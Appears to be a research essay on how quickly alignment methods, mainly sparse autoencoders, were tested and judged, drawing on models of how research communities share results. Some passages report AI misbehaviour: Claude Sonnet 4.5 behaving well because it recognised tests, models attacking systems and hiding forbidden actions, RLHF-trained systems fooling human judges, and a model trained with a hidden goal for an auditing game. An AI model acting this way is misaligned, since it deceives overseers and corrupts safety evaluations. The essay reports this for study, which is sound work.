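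People who join a method also produce new evidence about it, so a mistaken rush into a method can correct itself as results come in. When researchers abandon a method by mistake, nobody is testing it any more, so there are no new results to correct the mistake.

### How shared results can end a good idea too soon

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*, Zollman (2007) studied how researchers can mistakenly abandon a better method. In his opening example, four medical researchers give a new treatment a 33%, 49%, 51% and 66% chance of being better than the old one, which they already understand well. Each works on the treatment they think is better, so only two test the new one. The new treatment is better, but both tests come out slightly against it, which happens 16% of the time. After all four hear both results, even the most optimistic gives the new treatment only a 46%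 chance of being better. They all work on the old treatment from then on, which teaches them nothing about the new one, so they never discover their mistake. If the most optimistic researcher had heard only her own result, she would still have put the chance at 56% and run another test.

Zollman then simulated communities that differed in whose results each person saw, running each arrangement 10,000 times. Communities where everyone saw everything settled fastest, but they wrongly gave up on the better method most often. People arranged in a ring, who saw only their two neighbours' results, took much longer and were right more often. He also tested every possible network of six people. Four of the five most reliable had so few links that removing any one of them would have split the group, while the five fastest had all or nearly all of the possible links. Having fewer links helps because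 a run of unlucky results reaches fewer people, so somebody keeps testing the better method. Philosophers call it transient diversity when a community keeps several approaches going long enough to test them before settling on one. Unlike in Kitcher's account, nobody has to work on a theory they think is wrong in the hope of a prize.

The only permanent mistake Zollman's communities make is to drop a good method after a few discouraging results. When the new method is worse, they always find out, however enthusiastic they were at the start. So although people sometimes cite this work as a warning against bandwagons, the model is more relevant to how a boom ends than to how it begins. It supports agarriga's worry that the field overcorrected on SAEs better than it supports the complaint that too many people worked on them.

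Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, tested whether the effect persists by rerunning the simulations with a wider range of settings. Zollman had the old method succeed 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, a difference that is very hard to detect. With ten researchers each running 1,000 trials a round, the ring's advantage fell below two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and vanished at 52.5%. It also shrank as communities grew. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the ring was right every time and the fully connected community 99.12% of the time, but the ring took 1,977 rounds on average and the connected community took 20, a delay few fields would accept for a gain of less than one percentage point.

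The effect is strongest when there are few researchers, each collects little data and the methods are nearly equal in quality. Alignment is a small field with slow experiments, so it could well meet the first two conditions. Whether it meets the third depends on the methods. When two methods are nearly equal, though, choosing the worse one does little harm unless one of them has more room to improve. Even where the effect is real, Rosenstock and colleagues see better remedies than keeping people ignorant of good data. A community can have some members keep testing an unpopular method, or agree in advance how much evidence it needs before dropping one.

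Wu and O'Connor (2022), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, assessed which of the possible remedies were practical. They reject holding fewer conferences or slowing down journals, and they think it risky to encourage stubbornness, even though stubborn researchers help in some models. Their main recommendation is that funders give most of their money to the most promising approaches and reserve smaller amounts for the others. Funders could protect laboratories that work on unpopular approaches with long grants, pay extra to researchers who take the risk, or use weighted lotteries when experts disagree about what is promising. Wu and O'Connor also want companies to share their research after a delay, and universities to recruit more varied researchers and give more attention to those whom colleagues tend to ignore. They accept limits on communication only if they are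 temporary, as in the Event Horizon Telescope project, where four imaging teams worked separately on the same data before comparing their pictures of a black hole.

Several of these remedies need someone with an overview of the field and enough money to change it. Wu and O'Connor point out that such changes are easier where one or two funders dominate, and harder where companies pay for much of the research. They also warn that too much diversity can lead to permanent disagreement. Viola (2015), in *Some remarks on the division of cognitive labor*, adds that institutions already help determine how researchers spread out. Since no field leaves researchers entirely to themselves, the choice is between better and worse influences on them.

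### A simulated research community

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) simulates careers over a decade, which the simpler models leave out. A language model played thousands of researchers, who chose topics, submitted papers, reviewed each other's work and applied for grants. Research used up their budgets, and those who ran out left the field. The simulation assigned each researcher one of three strategies: explorers moved to distant topics, cautious explorers often moved to nearby ones, and exploiters stayed with what they knew.

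| Strategy | Papers accepted | Chance of at least one highly cited paper | Still active after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explorers | 29.8% | 62% | 41% |
| Cautious explorers | 37.2% | 84% | about 53% |
| Exploiters | 39.2% | 81% | about 53% |

A paper counted as highly cited if it was in the top tenth of its year group. The survival figures come from a separate set of runs. Jin and colleagues also compared communities with different mixtures of the strategies, measuring how evenly researchers spread over 53 topics on a scale from 0 to 1. Communities of mostly cautious explorers scored 0.11 higher than communities of mostly exploiters and ended with 8.5 more active topics. Communities of mostly explorers spread out widely at first but then lost more people, and over the decade they scored on average about 0.02 below the communities of mostly cautious explorers.

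Researchers who explore unpopular topics keep a field diverse only if they stay in it. Kitcher argues that an unpopular topic offers a better chance of credit. That may be true over a whole career, but a researcher whose papers keep getting rejected may not stay in the field that long.

The simulation can't show whether researchers choosing for themselves spread out well, because Jin and colleagues assigned the strategies and the simulated researchers did not choose topics based on how crowded they were. All of the simulated researchers ran on the same model, Qwen3-32B, so they may share habits that human researchers don't have. Instead of doing research, they submitted existing papers from 2016 to 2025 as their own, on a fixed list of topics. There was therefore no right answer for a more diverse community to find sooner, and no new method to start a boom.

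### Facts that decide between the models

These models give different results on whether free choice works, mainly because they rest on different assumptions about the field, many of which an observer could check.

How well researchers spread out probably depends most on what newcomers can see. If they see results that bear on whether a method is useful, their choices together make fairly good use of the evidence, and Kitcher's optimism is reasonable. Cascades become likely when newcomers see only which method respected people have chosen, or results on some other question.

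Booms also grow large when joining takes little effort and newcomers have no other projects, though these booms are not necessarily wasteful, since the people who join give up little. In the example with Alice and Bob, waste occurs when the effort of joining saves too little time, so estimating the waste requires a view of how urgent the problem is. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about the SAE boom and still disagree about how much effort it wasted.

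The risk of abandoning a method at the end of a boom depends mainly on how much worse it is than its rivals and whether anyone keeps testing it. A well-connected field can quickly drop a clearly worse method with little risk, but a quick consensus is more dangerous when the difference is small or the evidence is thin, especially if the remaining work reveals nothing about the abandoned method. Wu and O'Connor note that in real science a test of one theory often provides evidence about another, which makes abandoning a method less final than in Zollman's model. Comparisons of SAEs with linear probes are tests of this kind, and their timing largely determined how long newcomers to the SAE boom had to rely on other people's judgement.

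## How long it took to test sparse autoencoders

Bricken and colleagues published their SAE paper on 4 October 2023. The first large comparison of SAEs with simpler methods came out nearly 16 months later, in January 2025. That gap is the SAE's time to verdict, the time from a method's first influential demonstration to the first strong comparison that changed researchers' estimate of it.

One could also count only to earlier negative results, which gives 11 or 12 months. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, knew of only two previous studies in which SAEs had failed to help with a practical task. In September 2024, Chaudhary and Geiger found that SAE features (the items in an SAE's dictionary) were worse than ordinary neurons at separating facts about geography. In October, Farrell and colleagues found SAEs less effective than existing methods at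 removing knowledge about bioweapons from a model. But each study covered a single kind of task, and SAE researchers could reasonably expect better results on the next one.

Researchers also tested several hypotheses at once during the boom. They hoped that SAEs would beat simpler methods at practical tasks, such as detecting harmful requests. They also hoped that SAE features would be the concepts a model itself uses, and that SAEs would reveal things about models that nobody had thought to look for. This work rested on the theory of superposition, which explains why anyone would need an SAE to untangle a network. The evidence on these hypotheses differs a good deal.

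### From a small model to Claude

In autumn 2023 the evidence came from small models. Cunningham and colleagues relied on donated computing time and a few grants, and Bricken and colleagues studied a toy model. A comparison with linear probes would have settled little then, because anyone could have replied that larger models might have cleaner concepts or that better SAEs were on the way.

In 2024, researchers showed that they could train SAEs on large models. Templeton and colleagues trained them on Claude 3 Sonnet in May, and a team at OpenAI did the same for GPT-4 in June. In August, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a large collection of SAEs for its open Gemma 2 models, so outsiders could test good SAEs without training their own.

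Meanwhile, other researchers kept redesigning the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues list seven new versions between 26 April and 19 December 2024, or about one every five weeks. Most changed the rule for which features can be active at once.

Then several comparisons arrived almost together. Two came out in January 2025, and two studies of linear probes followed within a few months.

### Detecting a concept that researchers can name

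Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were ever going to help with ambitious goals, they should already make possible something that was hard before. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts because they expected SAEs to have an advantage there. A linear probe can use every number in a model's activations, so it may pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe restricted to a few SAE features should be less prone to this, and so should work better on new kinds of prompt.

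The 4,046 training examples combined harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. Smith and colleagues wrapped some of the harmful requests in jailbreaks, texts that trick a model into complying, for instance by asking it to play a character. They also made some harmful-looking prompts innocent, for instance by asking only how many words the text contained. They then tested the probes out of distribution on another 3,850 examples from other collections, with jailbreaks and ways of making prompts innocent that were not in the training data.

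Linear probes were nearly perfect on both sets. A single SAE feature could not even fit the training data. Probes that used about 20 features fit it and did well on fresh prompts of the same kind, but they were distinctly worse on the out-of-distribution set, where Smith and colleagues had expected them to outperform linear probes. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed only about half the gap. A linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's approximation of the activations instead of the activations themselves, which suggests that the SAE had discarded some information about harmful intent.

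This result has at least two explanations. The model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working as intended while the linear probe adds up many other concepts. Or the model may have the concept and the SAE missed it. Smith and colleagues could not tell which, but either way the SAE was the wrong tool for a task that a linear probe did well with little compute.

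They also point out that the comparison slightly favoured the linear probes. They had learned from their SAEs that the two training collections differed in formatting, such as whether prompts ended in brackets, and they removed these differences before the test. Otherwise, the linear probes might have learned to detect brackets.

Kantamneni and colleagues asked a similar question about 113 datasets. Some tasks were easy to state but hard to do, such as telling whether a headline had run on a newspaper's front page. They scored each probe by its AUC, the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen positive example above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Besides comparing the methods directly, they tested whether adding SAE probes would improve the final result for a practitioner who already has five standard methods and picks whichever does best on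 a validation set.

With plenty of balanced data it did not. The practitioner would have picked an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average score would have fallen slightly. Kantamneni and colleagues expected this, so they went on to four conditions in which an ordinary probe should struggle:

- very little data, down to two training examples;
- unbalanced data, with positive examples making up anything from 5% to 95% of the total;
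- wrong labels, with up to half of them flipped;
- test data that differed from the training data, for example because someone had translated it or replaced historical figures with cartoon characters.

SAE probes gave no overall advantage in any of them. For example, a feature that seemed to detect mentions of living rooms had an AUC of 0.99 on English text but only 0.64 on the French translation. It responded to the English phrase but not the French one, so it represented a narrower concept than its description suggested.

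A commenter on *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a summary of this work by its two lead authors, objected that even an ideal SAE might lose such a comparison. All the probes read the same layer of the model, which the researchers had chosen because the standard methods did best there. If the model has no single concept of front-page news at that layer, a perfect SAE has no feature for it either, but an ordinary probe can still combine many weak clues. Another commenter accepted much of this and agreed that the results matter little to someone who only wants to discover new features. But he had hoped SAEs would do more than that, and a tool that faithfully lists a model's concepts but omits the ones people need is much less useful in practice.

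The objection is a good one. It means that losing to linear probes is weak evidence about whether SAE features are the model's own concepts, though SAEs are still worse detectors than the probes.

### Steering, and a correction that took 16 months

The January 2025 comparison covered steering as well as detection. In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) sampled 500 descriptions of SAE features from a public list for each of four layers in two Gemma 2 models. They used each description as a concept and had a language model write texts with and without it. To test steering, they gave the Gemma models ordinary instructions while each method pushed the answers towards a concept. Another language model rated every answer from 0 to 2 on whether it contained the concept, followed the instruction and was fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that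 is all about the Golden Gate Bridge but ignores the instruction scores zero.

| Method | Steering score (0 to 2) | Detection score (AUC) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting (asking the model for the concept) | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of further training | 0.615 | – |
| Difference in means, a simple steering vector | 0.239 | 0.942 |
| SAE feature chosen by its published description | 0.165 | 0.695 |
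| SAE feature chosen with labelled examples | 0.157 | 0.917 |
| Linear probe | 0.098 | 0.940 |

SAEs did much worse than prompting and further training. They lost by a smaller margin to difference in means, which subtracts the average activations of texts without the concept from those of texts with it. SAEs beat linear probes at steering, although linear probes are excellent at detecting concepts.

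SAEs can be partly defended on their detection scores, because most of the gap came from the descriptions of the features rather than the features themselves. Language models had written the published descriptions, and many were shallow. When Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to pick the best feature for each concept, the SAE's score rose from 0.695 to 0.917. But the main advantage of an SAE is that it doesn't need labels, and even with them it scored barely higher than a method that only counts words, which reached 0.914.

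Better labels did not help steering in this comparison. In May 2026, however, Jørgensen and Hansen found in *Steering LLMs?* that better labels could help. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". For every feature and tag, they measured how well the feature's activity predicted the tag, and kept the best matches. Steering with these SAE features came close to the LoRA score on several forums, but still scored below prompting.

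This only partly reverses the original verdict. Jørgensen and Hansen kept only the 50 best matches from each forum, while Wu and colleagues had sampled from a general list, so the result shows that some SAE features steer well but is weak evidence about the average one. The new labels were also simpler, and prompting improved with them too. Even so, the 2025 comparison had underrated SAEs, and the correction took 16 months to appear, as long as the original verdict had taken. Zollman's model gives a reason to expect such slow corrections, since fewer people test a method once the field has turned away from it.

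Prompting is hard to beat because developers train these models to follow instructions, but it is of little use when researchers want to change something that instructions can't reliably change. Anthropic faced this problem in 2025, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 had become so good at recognising tests that its measured rate of misaligned behaviour fell to 0%. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for this awareness, the rate rose to about 8%. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that SAEs did no better than ordinary steering vectors at this task, although it seems ideal for them.

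### Whether SAE features are the model's own concepts

Bricken and colleagues lacked a good numerical measure of whether an SAE was working. Researchers later relied on several measures, including a score for how easy the features are to interpret. To compute it, one language model reads texts that activate a feature and describes what they have in common. Another then uses the description to predict which new texts will activate the feature.

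In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) checked these scores by applying SAEs to language models with random weights, which have no learned concepts to find. The scores did not distinguish the random models from the trained ones. This can happen because a random network still passes on information about the words it receives, and an SAE can find interpretable patterns in the words themselves. A high score therefore can't show that an SAE has found something the model learned.

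A more direct check needs activations whose true components are known. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial ones in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They drew 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made each activation by adding together an average of about 20 of them. A few directions appeared often and most appeared rarely, as features do in real models. The researchers then trained four popular SAE designs, giving each the correct dictionary size and number of active features.

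All four designs explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. Three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, nearly all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, and one of the other designs recovered 3 out of 3,200.

SAEs with the same reconstruction score can therefore differ greatly in how well they find the right concepts, so the score is a poor guide to whether an SAE has found them. The low figures are harder to apply to real models. The artificial data had about 20 directions active at once in 100 dimensions, which may make it more crowded than real activations. The SAEs that Korznikov and colleagues trained on a real model with 2,304 dimensions used 80 to 320 features at a time, which is fewer relative to the number of dimensions. But features in real models are often correlated,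 which probably makes them harder to separate.

In a separate experiment on real models, they restricted some SAEs by holding parts of them at or near random starting values. If the usual scores measured what an SAE had learned, these SAEs should have done far worse than ordinary ones. The mildest restriction let the dictionary's directions move only a limited distance from where they began. SAEs with such restrictions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 when a single feature had to detect a concept, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of editing facts, such as changing Paris's country to Japan while keeping its language French.

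Harsher handicaps lowered scores more. Fixing the directions completely lowered the explained variation from 0.85 to 0.58 in one design, and the editing score from about 0.73 to about 0.6 in another. So ordinary SAEs do learn something in training, but much less than the standard scores suggest. Korznikov and colleagues present their findings as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on the method.

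### What the tests ruled out

Together, the comparisons fairly firmly rule out the hypothesis that SAEs like those of 2024 are generally better than existing methods that take little compute at detecting a concept, or steering a model towards it, when researchers can already name the concept and collect examples of it. They also show that good reconstruction and interpretable features are not enough to prove that an SAE has found the model's own concepts.

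The first conclusion would be stronger if the tests had been more independent. AxBench, the harmful-intent study and the main experiments of Kantamneni and colleagues all used Gemma 2 models and SAEs from Gemma Scope or derived from it. Nanda and Rajamanoharan worked on two of the three, so the same mistake could have affected more than one test. Kantamneni and colleagues reduced this risk by repeating their core results on a Llama model with SAEs from another group. They also compared eight SAE designs and found no statistically significant improvement from the oldest to the newest.

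Smith and colleagues changed course because other teams were getting negative results on different tasks, and the few clear wins for SAEs came from rather narrow settings, such as stopping a model from writing regular expressions (a notation for text searches). They did not think their own result was enough by itself. They argued that if SAEs were the large advance people had hoped for, it should not have been so hard to find tasks where SAEs beat other methods.

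Nobody has ruled out a better SAE. Smith and colleagues say it is extremely hard to tell a fundamental flaw from one that somebody will fix, and the design can matter a lot, as TopK showed by recovering 43% in the artificial test.

### Why the verdict took 16 months

DeepMind's researchers came to think they could have learned all this sooner. In their retrospective of 1 December 2025, Nanda and colleagues write that they turned to SAEs in the hope of making any activation interpretable. In the first six months after the Anthropic paper, they learned little about whether this was possible. They did learn that the method still worked on large models, and that new designs could approximate activations more closely with the same number of features. A perfect approximation would have been wonderful but was never likely, and nobody knew how small the error had to be before an SAE became useful,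 or what a slightly smaller error would make possible.

The researchers learned far more from proxy tasks, which are measurable tasks on today's models that stand in for the real goal of the research. The harmful-intent study used one to test the prediction that probes built on a few interpretable features would work better on new data. The prediction was largely wrong, which work on reconstruction error could not have shown.

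Some people noticed the problem with the measure at the time. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing a layer's activations with an SAE's approximation made a language model much worse at predicting text. By his estimate, the altered model performed only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. He thought many people outside the field had missed this because papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small. An increase in prediction error from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than one from 4.5 to 5.0. Nanda replied that this seemed true, but that "we just don't know how to evaluate SAE quality".

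Bushnaq's point also justifies the work on reconstruction better than the retrospective does, since such a large loss of information could have explained any failure on a practical task. But the researchers who reduced the reconstruction error seldom went on to run the practical task.

Another reason for the delay is that new SAEs were cheap to train. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of theirs in about 12 hours on a single A100, a common AI chip, which comes to about $24 at $2 an hour. A researcher with a new idea for an SAE could train one overnight, plot its reconstruction error against that of earlier designs and have the main result of a paper. Comparing SAEs fairly with other methods took much more work. Kantamneni and colleagues had to assemble 113 datasets and tune five competing methods, with a good chance of a negative result.

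Exploration usually benefits when experiments are easy to run, because people can try more ideas. In this case, the experiment that was easy to run could not answer the important question, however many people ran it.

Weak baselines were another problem because they made SAEs look useful. In October 2024, researchers at Anthropic reported that classifiers built on SAE features slightly outperformed those built on raw activations, based on a single dataset on a topic in biology. For each text, they took each feature's highest value across all the words, and they did the same with the raw activations to keep the comparison fair. This method works well for SAE features, which are usually inactive unless their concept appears, but poorly for raw activations, because the individual numbers usually have no meaning of their own.

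Kantamneni and colleagues repeated this on 60 of their datasets. SAE probes that used only the last word of a text beat the ordinary probes 2.2% of the time. Taking the highest value over the whole text raised this to 19.6%, but it fell to 8.7% once the ordinary probes were given a better way to combine information from the whole text.

*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* describes this as a pattern. Several times, a promising result for SAEs disappeared when the two lead authors tried harder to find a good competing method. At one point SAEs seemed to win on very noisy datasets, but only because the researchers had picked the best method for each dataset after seeing the test scores. They had wanted SAEs to win, and an earlier post about the same project had been more positive. If careful researchers seeking a fair test could fool themselves this often, some of the encouraging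 results from 2024 probably have similar faults.

The verdict on SAEs could probably have come about half a year sooner. AxBench needed good SAEs for a capable open model, and it appeared about five months after Gemma Scope supplied them, which is not slow. DeepMind's team was in a better position. It published a new SAE design on 1 May 2024, and linear probes were already an old method, so it could probably have run a version of the harmful-intent test that summer, around nine or ten months into the boom. But six of that year's seven new designs were out by the end of July, so even this earlier verdict would have come too late to redirect most of the work on them.

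### The case for discovery

The hypothesis that survived best is that SAEs help people find things they were not looking for. Peng and colleagues base their defence of SAEs on it. Nanda and colleagues accept much of it, calling SAEs a powerful tool for unsupervised discovery, but they advise researchers who already know what they want to study to build a dataset instead. The discoveries they credit to SAEs include signs that a model keeps track of whether it knows facts about a particular person or thing, and evidence that models plan ahead.

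The most deliberate test of discovery was an auditing game run by Marks and colleagues, who trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked teams of other researchers to find it. Three of the four teams succeeded, and SAEs were among the tools that helped. But semantic search, which finds passages in the training data by their meaning, was a strong baseline. The game shows that SAEs can help uncover a hidden goal, but not that the teams needed them or that SAEs would beat semantic search in a direct comparison. SAEs may matter more when an auditor has the model but not its training data, because the auditor couldn't then search that data.

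Kantamneni and colleagues also found by accident that one SAE feature, which seemed to respond to ungrammatical sentences, often didn't match the labels in CoLA, a well-known dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical English. When they checked the mismatches, the feature was usually right. They asked three language models to judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority verdict differed from the dataset's label for about a quarter of them. On those sentences, the single feature was considerably more accurate than an ordinary probe trained on the faulty labels.

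They later found that people could spot the same errors by examining where an ordinary probe disagreed with the labels. The SAE had made the errors easier to notice, partly because Neuronpedia, a website for browsing SAE features, already displayed the texts that activate each one. They suggest that people using SAEs might win a contest that requires a lot of interpretability work in a short time. Such a contest would test the discovery hypothesis much better than probing does, since it would measure how quickly people notice something rather than how accurately a classifier detects what they have already noticed.

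The theory of superposition is also still in dispute. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field misread its main evidence for the theory. Early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, and attributed this to superposition. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire and used to accept that explanation, now blames flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. He reports that with ordinary improvements to the architecture, and no change in the network's size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret.

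He offers this as a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers could study neurons directly and would have much less reason to train SAEs. The 2025 comparisons could not have shown whether he is right, because they tested SAEs against probes and prompts, and a linear probe can beat an SAE whether or not the network packs its concepts together.

Anthropic has continued to work on SAEs. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) call them a valuable tool and introduce another variant, which averages activations over a whole turn of a conversation. But Anthropic's interpretability team now gives less priority to the larger project that SAEs were meant to serve. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had historically focused on fully understanding neural networks by decomposing them into interpretable parts, but over the past year had shifted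 substantially towards work likely to help with safety either immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

Lindsey attributes the change mainly to new needs in safety work. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch fewer faults, and monitors that inspect activations become more important. Claude and other models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside the models at the time.

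These are reasons to work on something more urgent, and they would apply even if SAEs had done well in every comparison. DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, so two of the groups that did most to build up SAE research no longer mainly aim for complete decomposition, although no test has shown that it is impossible.

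## How quickly other alignment methods were confirmed or ruled out

Whether 16 months was slow for SAEs depends on how long other alignment methods took. The comparison has to include methods that did well, because failures may be quicker or slower to judge than successes. The table compares SAEs with four other methods. RLHF appears twice because people had two different hopes for it, which researchers confirmed or ruled out years apart.

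| Claim | First demonstration | First strong comparison | Time to verdict | Verdict | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast-consistent search finds what a model takes to be true | December 2022 | December 2023 | 12 months | No, it finds whatever stands out most | Precise claim, open code, little compute needed |
| SAEs beat simpler methods at detecting and steering | October 2023 | January 2025 | nearly 16 months | Mostly no | Few baselines, and a wait for good public SAEs |
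| Linear probes can tell when a model lies | February 2025 | June 2026 | 16 months | Only when a prompt causes the lie | Doubt about whether the test models were lying |
| Steering vectors control behaviour | May 2023 | January 2025 | 20 months | Weaker than prompting, but useful where prompting fails | No common test |
| RLHF makes language models follow instructions | June 2017 | early 2022 | under 5 years | Yes | A wait for capable language models |
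| RLHF is enough for alignment | June 2017 | September 2024 | over 7 years | No | Errors that people miss are hard to measure |

Several of these dates are judgement calls, since a comparison that convinces one researcher may not convince another. The table also leaves out every method that nobody has yet compared with a good alternative, so typical times are probably longer than those listed.

### Contrast-consistent search

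Burns and colleagues tested contrast-consistent search on six models and ten sets of questions. It answered 71.2% of the questions correctly, against 67.2% when they asked the models directly and corrected for any bias towards one answer. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. Another result was more exciting for anyone who wanted a lie detector. When they put wrongly answered questions in the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the accuracy of contrast-consistent search on that model didn't fall. *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge* points out that the misleading prompts had badly affected only one of the six models, so the other five provided little evidence about whether the method stays accurate when a model is misled.

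The method chooses the probe with the lowest average value of

[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

where p(yes) is the probability that the probe gives to the "yes" version of a question being true, and p(no) is the same for the "no" version. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, and the second is zero when the probe is certain that one version is false.

Burns and colleagues thought that few features other than truth would do well on this score. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, by a team at Google DeepMind and Google Research, proves that any yes-or-no property of the questions can get a perfect score. For example, a probe could give the "yes" version of a question a probability of 1 and the "no" version 0 if the question mentions an animal, and do the reverse if it doesn't. Both terms of the score would then be zero for every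 question, even though the probe uses no information about which answer is correct.

The proof shows only that such probes exist, so the team also ran experiments to test whether training would find them. In one, they gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, film reviews to classify as positive or negative. They told the model that Alice was an expert whose answers everyone copied, and after each review they added that Alice thought it was positive or negative, chosen at random. Contrast-consistent search classified the reviews well without Alice's opinions, but when they were included, it predicted her opinion accurately and failed to predict whether the review was positive. Two standard ways of finding patterns in unlabelled data did the same.

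*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* also tested a subtler prompt, which only described Alice as an anti-capitalist who always answers wrongly about companies and correctly about everything else. About half of the probes then learned Alice's view instead of the truth. The probes differed only in their random starting values, so a user with no labels could not tell which kind they had. This result makes it harder to blame the method's earlier failure on a prompt that all but told the model to copy Alice.

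The original paper already contained evidence for part of this verdict. In *Contrast pairs drive the empirical performance* (2023), Emmons pointed to a table in that paper comparing the new score with two much older techniques, which look for the main difference between the "yes" and "no" activations without any special conditions about truth. They reached 69.2% and 69.8% accuracy, or 97% and 98% of the new method's, so nearly all of its accuracy came from pairing the statements. Emmons wrote that he had repeatedly heard other researchers credit the consistency conditions and had heard almost no mention of the pairs. Many people who discussed the paper had evidently missed what the table implied.

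Other critics found practical problems during 2023. Burns and colleagues had used equal numbers of examples with each answer. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, a post from August, showed that the method can fail when the numbers are unequal, and someone without labels can't check whether they are. In *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang reproduced an improvement to the method and tried to remove its last use of labels, which was to decide which end of the direction meant "true".

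Researchers have kept working on the method since the verdict. Laurito and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, tried to keep the probe from picking up prominent but irrelevant features by grouping the activations and normalising each group separately. Schouten and Bloem (2025) rewrote the search as a standard linear algebra problem with an exact solution and got similar accuracy. A successor to the method, which looks for a set of labels that are consistent and mutually predictable according to the model, has a related weakness. When *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) defined good poems as those that mention the sun, the successor did no better than guessing, because the model's concept of a good poem does not single out the sun.

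Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested a wider range of such methods on more realistic data. They included methods that train on labelled easy questions and are intended to generalize to hard ones. When the task was to sort politicians' statements into true and false, most methods sorted them by political leaning instead. Nor was any method reliable when the training data were unbalanced or when some questions had no definite answer. Combining methods helped only partly.

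The broader idea that models represent truth as a direction has held up better. According to *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025), a growing body of work finds such a direction for a simple kind of truth, which is agreement with most of the examples in the training data. Burns and colleagues hoped to find out what a model knows when people are mistaken, but a direction that tracks what most texts say may repeat those mistakes.

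### The two verdicts on RLHF

The strong comparison for instruction following came in early 2022 with InstructGPT, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 trained with RLHF. People preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. Christiano and colleagues had demonstrated RLHF on games and simulated robots nearly five years earlier, but for most of that time language models weren't good enough to test it on following instructions. OpenAI's researchers published the comparison together with the model, so the method was confirmed almost as soon as somebody had tried it on a broad range of instructions.

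Researchers could quickly confirm that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) made people prefer a model's answers, because they only had to show people pairs of answers and ask which they preferred. But RLHF trains a model to produce answers that people prefer, so the same test can't show whether people prefer them for bad reasons.

Evidence of that problem dates from the method's introduction in 2017, when OpenAI described a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to put its hand between the object and the camera, so that it seemed to the human judges to be grasping it. In 2022, Burns and colleagues gave the general argument as a reason to avoid human labels. Neither this example nor the argument shows how often the problem occurs in language models. To measure that, researchers need to compare human judges' verdicts before and after RLHF on questions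 that the researchers can answer but the judges can't easily check.

Wen and colleagues published such an experiment in September 2024. Canavan and colleagues summarise the result as showing that RLHF can make models more convincing to people without making them more accurate. The InstructGPT paper had come out 30 months earlier, and RLHF had since become a standard part of training commercial chatbots. Many people were working with the method, but nearly all of them could make progress by raising the ratings.

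Perhaps few alignment researchers ever thought RLHF was enough, so the 2024 result changed few minds. For those who already doubted it, the seven years in the table measure how long it took to get good evidence for what they believed. That evidence still matters to people who were less sure, including those who decide how to train and release models. In 2026, developers still rely on human feedback, and Canavan and colleagues expect its faults to grow as models take on work that people are less able to judge.

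### Steering vectors and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 audit

AxBench compared steering methods in January 2025 and found that simple steering vectors scored far below prompting. Steering vectors have since become better regarded because researchers found a task that they could do but prompting could not.

Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card*, the safety report published with the model in autumn 2025, describes a test of 100 invented situations that tempt the model to misbehave. In one, it has a chance to delete evidence of its misconduct just before an inspection. The model misbehaved in none of the 100. But in more than 80% of them it wrote that the situation looked like a test, so it might have behaved well because it thought someone was watching. Telling the model that the situation was real would not have settled this, because it might not have believed the claim.

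The researchers therefore picked 14 directions in the model's activations that seemed related to tests or fiction. Ten were SAE features. The other four were ordinary steering vectors, each made from a pair of contrasting prompts, such as "The following is a fictional scenario" and "The following is a real scenario". They then steered the model away from each direction in turn.

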